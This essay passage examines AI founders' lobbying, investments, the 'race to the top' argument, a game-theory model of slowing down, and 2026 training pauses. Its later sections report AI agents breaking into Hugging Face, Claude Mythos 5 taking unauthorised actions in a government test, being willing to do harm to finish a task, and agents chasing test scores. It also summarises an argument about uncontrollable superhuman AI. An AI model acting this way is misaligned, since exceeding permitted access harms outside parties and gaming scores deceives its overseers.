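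Defenders of the founders usually point out that their opponents spend heavily too. Leading the Future had raised about six times as much by the end of 2025 as Anthropic gave to Public First Action. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, though much of Meta's lobbying had nothing to do with AI. These figures are good evidence that a safety lobby has not bought control of policy in Washington. But they do little to show that either side's influence is legitimate, because a contest between two groups of very rich people can leave out most of the people whom AI will affect.

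Founders also have more power when they make a rule than when they ask for one. Congress can ignore an outline for a law that Amodei publishes, but legislators have nothing to vote on if companies agree among themselves how far AI may exceed human ability, as Altman and Brockman proposed. If legislators refuse to regulate, the founders still decide by themselves what to train and when to release it, which gives them more power than a lobbyist has.

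Public money would help most with the evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that a government wanted 50 of them at each of five companies, at $500,000 a year each, including equipment and support. That would cost $125 million a year, about what Leading the Future had raised by the end of 2025. A levy on frontier companies could easily cover it. Washington Mutual's history suggests that the levy should go into a public fund, with the legislature setting the evaluators' budget, so that no regulator has to worry about losing its biggest customer. Evaluators chosen and paid this way could also say no to a company without risking next year's work.

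Governments also need their own experts, or they will just be paying other people to form their opinions. Britain has gone further than most, and its AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on testing models. Officials with security clearance could read evidence that a company won't publish and tell legislators whether the redactions were justified. Byrne's committee currently has to take Anthropic's word for it. The main difficulty is hiring, because a government laboratory faces the same competition from $400,000 jobs that Karpf described.

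Disclosure is a cheaper remedy that would let voters and reporters see the influence, though it would not stop it. Congress could publish each fellow's funder beside the fellow's name, and require non-profits that campaign in elections to list their large donors. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little and settle some of the argument.

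Ordinary federal rulemaking is also more open than the guest lists suggest, because agencies have to invite and consider written comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through comments alone. They did not measure whether officials followed the better evidence, and a company that can get a private meeting may not need to write a careful comment.

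If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei wants, companies could no longer dismiss them. Much would then depend on who wrote the detailed rules. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal will probably be well informed, since Anthropic is one of the few organisations that have tried the arrangement. But legislators should treat it as they would a bank's suggestions for the rules on bank examiners, because Anthropic has an interest in how it is inspected.

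## Why do they keep building what they warn about?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus warned buyers of "existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. But Amodei gives much the same warning in his own essays, and his company keeps training larger models.

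Some critics think the founders don't mean their warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Other critics call the warnings advertising, which they could be even if the founders believed them. A harsher group accepts that the founders are sincere and thinks they are doing something terrible. Proof of sincerity would answer Giansiracusa but strengthen this last group's objection, because someone who sells a product they believe may kill everyone is more to blame than someone who thinks it harmless.

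### Tallinn's investments

Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), and Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round that May. He had already invested in DeepMind. In 2024 he told Hsu that he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to "displace investors that do not care". He said he also tried not to speed the companies up and was always a small investor. In the same conversation he called experiments at the frontier "completely reckless", though he was part-owner of a company that was running them.

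Tallinn's money displaces other investors only if the company would have raised the same amount without him. If a start-up wants $100 million and has offers of $200 million from others, his money replaces somebody else's. If it has offers of only $60 million, his money makes the company bigger. Tallinn led Anthropic's round when the company was a few months old and had no product, and a lead investor usually reassures the others, so it is hard to call his part small. But the founders had helped to build GPT-3 and would presumably have found other backers. The next big backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, which supports Tallinn's worry about who else might invest.

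Tallinn had little influence over Anthropic. He told Hsu in 2026 that he had turned down a seat on its board because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute. That was probably right for someone who campaigns for rules on AI companies, but he gave up the most direct way of influencing this one. As the company grew, he said, each stakeholder had less say. He had no direct part in its decision to hold back Claude Mythos that spring, and he did not think he could make any company do something it didn't want to. He also had doubts about safety research, since much of it has helped make models more capable, and he was more confident that he was having an effect on the world than that the effect was good.

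In December 2026 Tallinn went further than Amodei ever has. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reported that he told the BBC humanity could face extinction in the next few years and called for a moratorium on training new models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him as saying, "That process needs to stop." People could go on using existing models, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). A moratorium would leave Anthropic with nothing new to sell, and Tallinn has a very valuable stake in the company. Hsu mentioned $10 billion, but he got the figure from an AI system and warned that it might be totally wrong. It is therefore difficult to accuse Tallinn of speaking out of financial self-interest, but his own account of the investment suggests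 that his reasons for making it have not held up well.

Dustin Moskovitz is another funder who backed Anthropic as a careful AI company and now wants it to be much more careful. He was a non-voting observer on its board, and *The New York Times* reported that he has repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control (quoted at length in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

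### Musk's changes of mind

Elon Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause, with his name near the top. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would build it himself and try to do it well.

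The pause would have barely affected Musk's own AI work. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, Grok, was weaker than that when it came out in November 2023. A six-month pause starting in March would have held OpenAI back until September while Musk hired researchers and bought chips, which may be why he signed. But he had been warning about AI since 2014 and giving the institute money since 2015, so he would probably have signed whatever his business plans were. Both explanations may be true. Either way, his signature shows little about how much he would give up to slow AI development.

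After signing the letter, Musk did not join the industry's calls for a slowdown until September 2026, when he wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's essay appeared, Berkowitz reported. Nobody has reported SpaceXAI delaying a model since then. Musk's behaviour fits the charge of insincerity better than any other founder's, but inconsistency would explain it just as well.

### The race to the top

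Musk was repeating a pattern in which people who feared a race to build AI added another company to it. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk that each of the leading laboratories set out to be the safer one, beginning with DeepMind, whose scientific founders met at a lecture on safety.

Amodei argues that one more careful company can still help, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A leading company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and good researchers choose to work there partly for that reason. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk give the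 public a standard for judging other companies.

He admits that there is "a real tension here". A leading company does more to pull the others up, but it also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the method still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. That concession is awkward because it means Anthropic could get part of the benefit from second place while speeding up the field less.

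If the theory is right, rivals should adopt burdensome practices soon after Anthropic does, without a law or an accident to push them. If it is wrong, they will copy only the easy ones, or Anthropic will lower its standards to keep up with them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how capable its models were. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That looks like the race to the top working, although such a policy takes little effort to write and the British government had been asking companies for one. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise within hours, but OpenAI's programme turned out narrower than he had promised. Amodei wrote in June that other companies had come to agree with positions Anthropic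 had held for years. They may have, but by then their models were also much more dangerous, which would have changed some minds without any example from Anthropic.

The evidence on the other side includes Anthropic's own policy. *Time* reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan explained that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. In this case, competition lowered Anthropic's standards. It is also easier to see Anthropic speeding up AI development than raising its rivals' standards. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because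 they think it has brought the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

A better test is Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait delays its work, and no law requires it. If OpenAI and Google adopt something similar within a year, Amodei will have a good example of his theory working. The theory will look much worse if Anthropic quietly abandons the wait.

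### A game for two companies

The usual reason given for not stopping is that stopping alone achieves nothing. Tallinn told Hsu that a company which slows down only removes itself from the race, and Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A small example shows what that comparison assumes. Companies A and B each choose to slow down or to race, and the illustrative scores run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

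| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

This result assumes that each company chooses once, cannot see what the other is doing, and cannot make a binding deal. But companies start training new models every few months, so A could slow down for as long as B does and speed up again if B cheats. A would need reliable information about what B is doing, which embedded evaluators might supply. A law would also change the result. If a fine takes 2 points from a company that races, slowing is the better choice whatever the other company does.

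The scores also leave out the disaster the founders say they fear. Suppose both companies lose 2 points if either races, because even one racer might build the dangerous system. A then prefers to slow if B slows, but still prefers to race if B races, since the 2 points are lost either way. Now suppose both companies lose 2 points for each company that races, because two racers are twice as dangerous as one. If B races, A gets −1 by slowing and −2 by racing, so A should slow down even if B doesn't.

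| Change to the game | A's best choice if B slows | A's best choice if B races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Race | Race |
| A fine of 2 points for racing | Slow | Slow |
| Both lose 2 points if anyone races | Slow | Race |
| Both lose 2 points for each company that races | Slow | Slow |

The competitive trap is therefore a good excuse only for a founder who thinks his own company adds little to the danger. Amodei does, and he believes that a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger for everybody, so his case for continuing rests much more on the race to the top than on the trap. Anyone who doubts that theory but takes the danger as seriously as he does should conclude that Anthropic ought to slow down, regardless of what OpenAI does.

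The trap also persuades few people outside the industry. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says that when companies blame "competitive pressure", the public will hear that they don't want to stop making money while everyone else does. That interpretation is unkind, but it has some basis, because the 4 in the table is mostly money.

### Doom marketing

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, published its June suggestion about a slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous. On the day of the share sale, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a group of security researchers, complained that the first frontier company to go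 public was also the one that spreads the most fear. Its post, *How about that Anthropic IPO?* (2026), cites a May *Forbes* estimate that each of the seven co-founders owned just over 1.7% of the company. At the June valuation, each stake was worth about $16 billion. A milder analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's talk of safety as part of a long-term strategy that strengthens its market position.

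A warning about an AI model can also advertise it. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had escaped notice for nearly two decades. Any bank that read the warning would have wanted the model, if only to find its own flaws before somebody else did. But Anthropic held the model back, and Axios reports that the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. The administration has blocked the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, a step that Tallinn welcomed, according to Daily Baltic. These events count against the idea that the warnings were a sales campaign.

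OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is also hard to explain as marketing. Altman told *Fortune* in September that the company was waiting because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons, and OpenAI could still go public later. But if it had been spreading alarm to sell shares, it would presumably have gone ahead with the sale.

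Anthropic did sell shares, in what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, and the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The rise suggests that the delay wasn't much of a financial sacrifice, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. The essay also included a plan for regulation, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated all weekend. The accusation that the warnings are marketing explains the timing and tone of some announcements fairly well, but it doesn't explain the request for a law that could block the company's own products.

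### How far did they slow down?

On 12 September, David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge was clever, because several founders had just said they wanted to go more slowly and nobody was stopping them. It was also a little unfair, because a refusal would not have proved that Amodei was seeking regulatory capture. In the simplest game-theory model of the race, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still races when its rival does.

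Both companies had already paused some training that summer in response to accidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than ones that companies decide on case by case.

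| Company | What it did | Announced | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training | August 2026 | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models | About 1 September | Several weeks | Two incidents with its own agents |
| OpenAI | Put off its share offering | 12 September | At least until 2027 | Too much safety work |
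| Anthropic | Put off training its next model | 30 November | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Wait before new models help to improve later ones | 30 November | 14 days | To prevent full recursive self-improvement |

Only Anthropic's November steps came after the dare, and they were more than symbolic. Amodei said that the company was moving over 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, but outsiders can't easily check that. The company announced the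 delay on the same day it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack requires too much computing power to be practical.

The delay is still short. In September Amodei had written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, then even a complete stop of six weeks would leave 46 working weeks in the year, enough for 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. The delay was also far from a complete stop. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it did not affect the models already on sale, and the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.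 Anthropic is moving more slowly than it had planned, but probably no more slowly than it did in the past.

Anthropic's rivals did less. OpenAI let in outside assessors and proposed shared limits on superintelligence on 30 November, but it seems to have announced no new delay of its own. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Sacks still called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture on the day Anthropic announced its delay, so apparently nobody could have satisfied him by taking up the dare.

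### People who want training to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that slowing AI development will not help unless somebody finds a different way to build machines far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training by reward can leave a system with goals only loosely related to what its developers intended. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar because it meant energy, then invented sweeteners that contain none. They argue that a far more capable machine with equally odd goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and that people could not defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that supervises all large collections of advanced chips and bans research on more powerful AI, backed by military force if a country refuses.

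The failures of 2026 give this argument some support. According to Nolan, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to do harm to complete its task, which nobody had asked for. But Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents had been pursuing a test score and had no longer-term plan. Both companies traced part of the trouble to faulty reinforcement-learning environments, which engineers can repair. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such repairs work only while the machine is too weak to prevent them. Whether they are right depends on how suddenly models become strong enough to do so, and nobody has good evidence about that.

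People who want more restraint disagreed about the employees' July letter. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, thought it should be a wake-up call that a thousand employees were begging the government to slow them down. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, Soares called the letter decent by 2024 standards but far from real candour. The most common complaint was that the signatories could just stop. One defender, Vie McCoy, replied that they were asking the government for international coordination, which no company can achieve alone. That fairly describes a treaty, but as the newsletter pointed out, it doesn't explain why a chief executive who signed could not also have offered a date or draft criteria for slowing down.

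By November some of the anger was directed at Anthropic. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signatories. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of a campaigner for faster AI development, also signed, so the signatories are unlikely to have agreed on a remedy. The organisers have their own ties to the industry, since Hendrycks has advised Musk's competing company and Tallinn sits on the centre's board. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them.

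Some current employees of AI companies agree with the protesters. VandeHei and Allen cite a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is good, but it is an argument for not training them in the first place, which is what some employees want.

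OpenAI's broader answer, given in June, is that "democratic governments" and "not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is a respectable principle, but it leaves OpenAI free to continue until governments act. Amodei's answer is more direct. He cites both the danger of falling behind authoritarian states and his belief that careful developers can make the technology safe, and he promises that Anthropic would halt its work if it ever concluded otherwise. He has not said what evidence would change his mind or who besides Anthropic would judge it, so an employee who thinks the time to halt has already come has no stated standard to hold him to.
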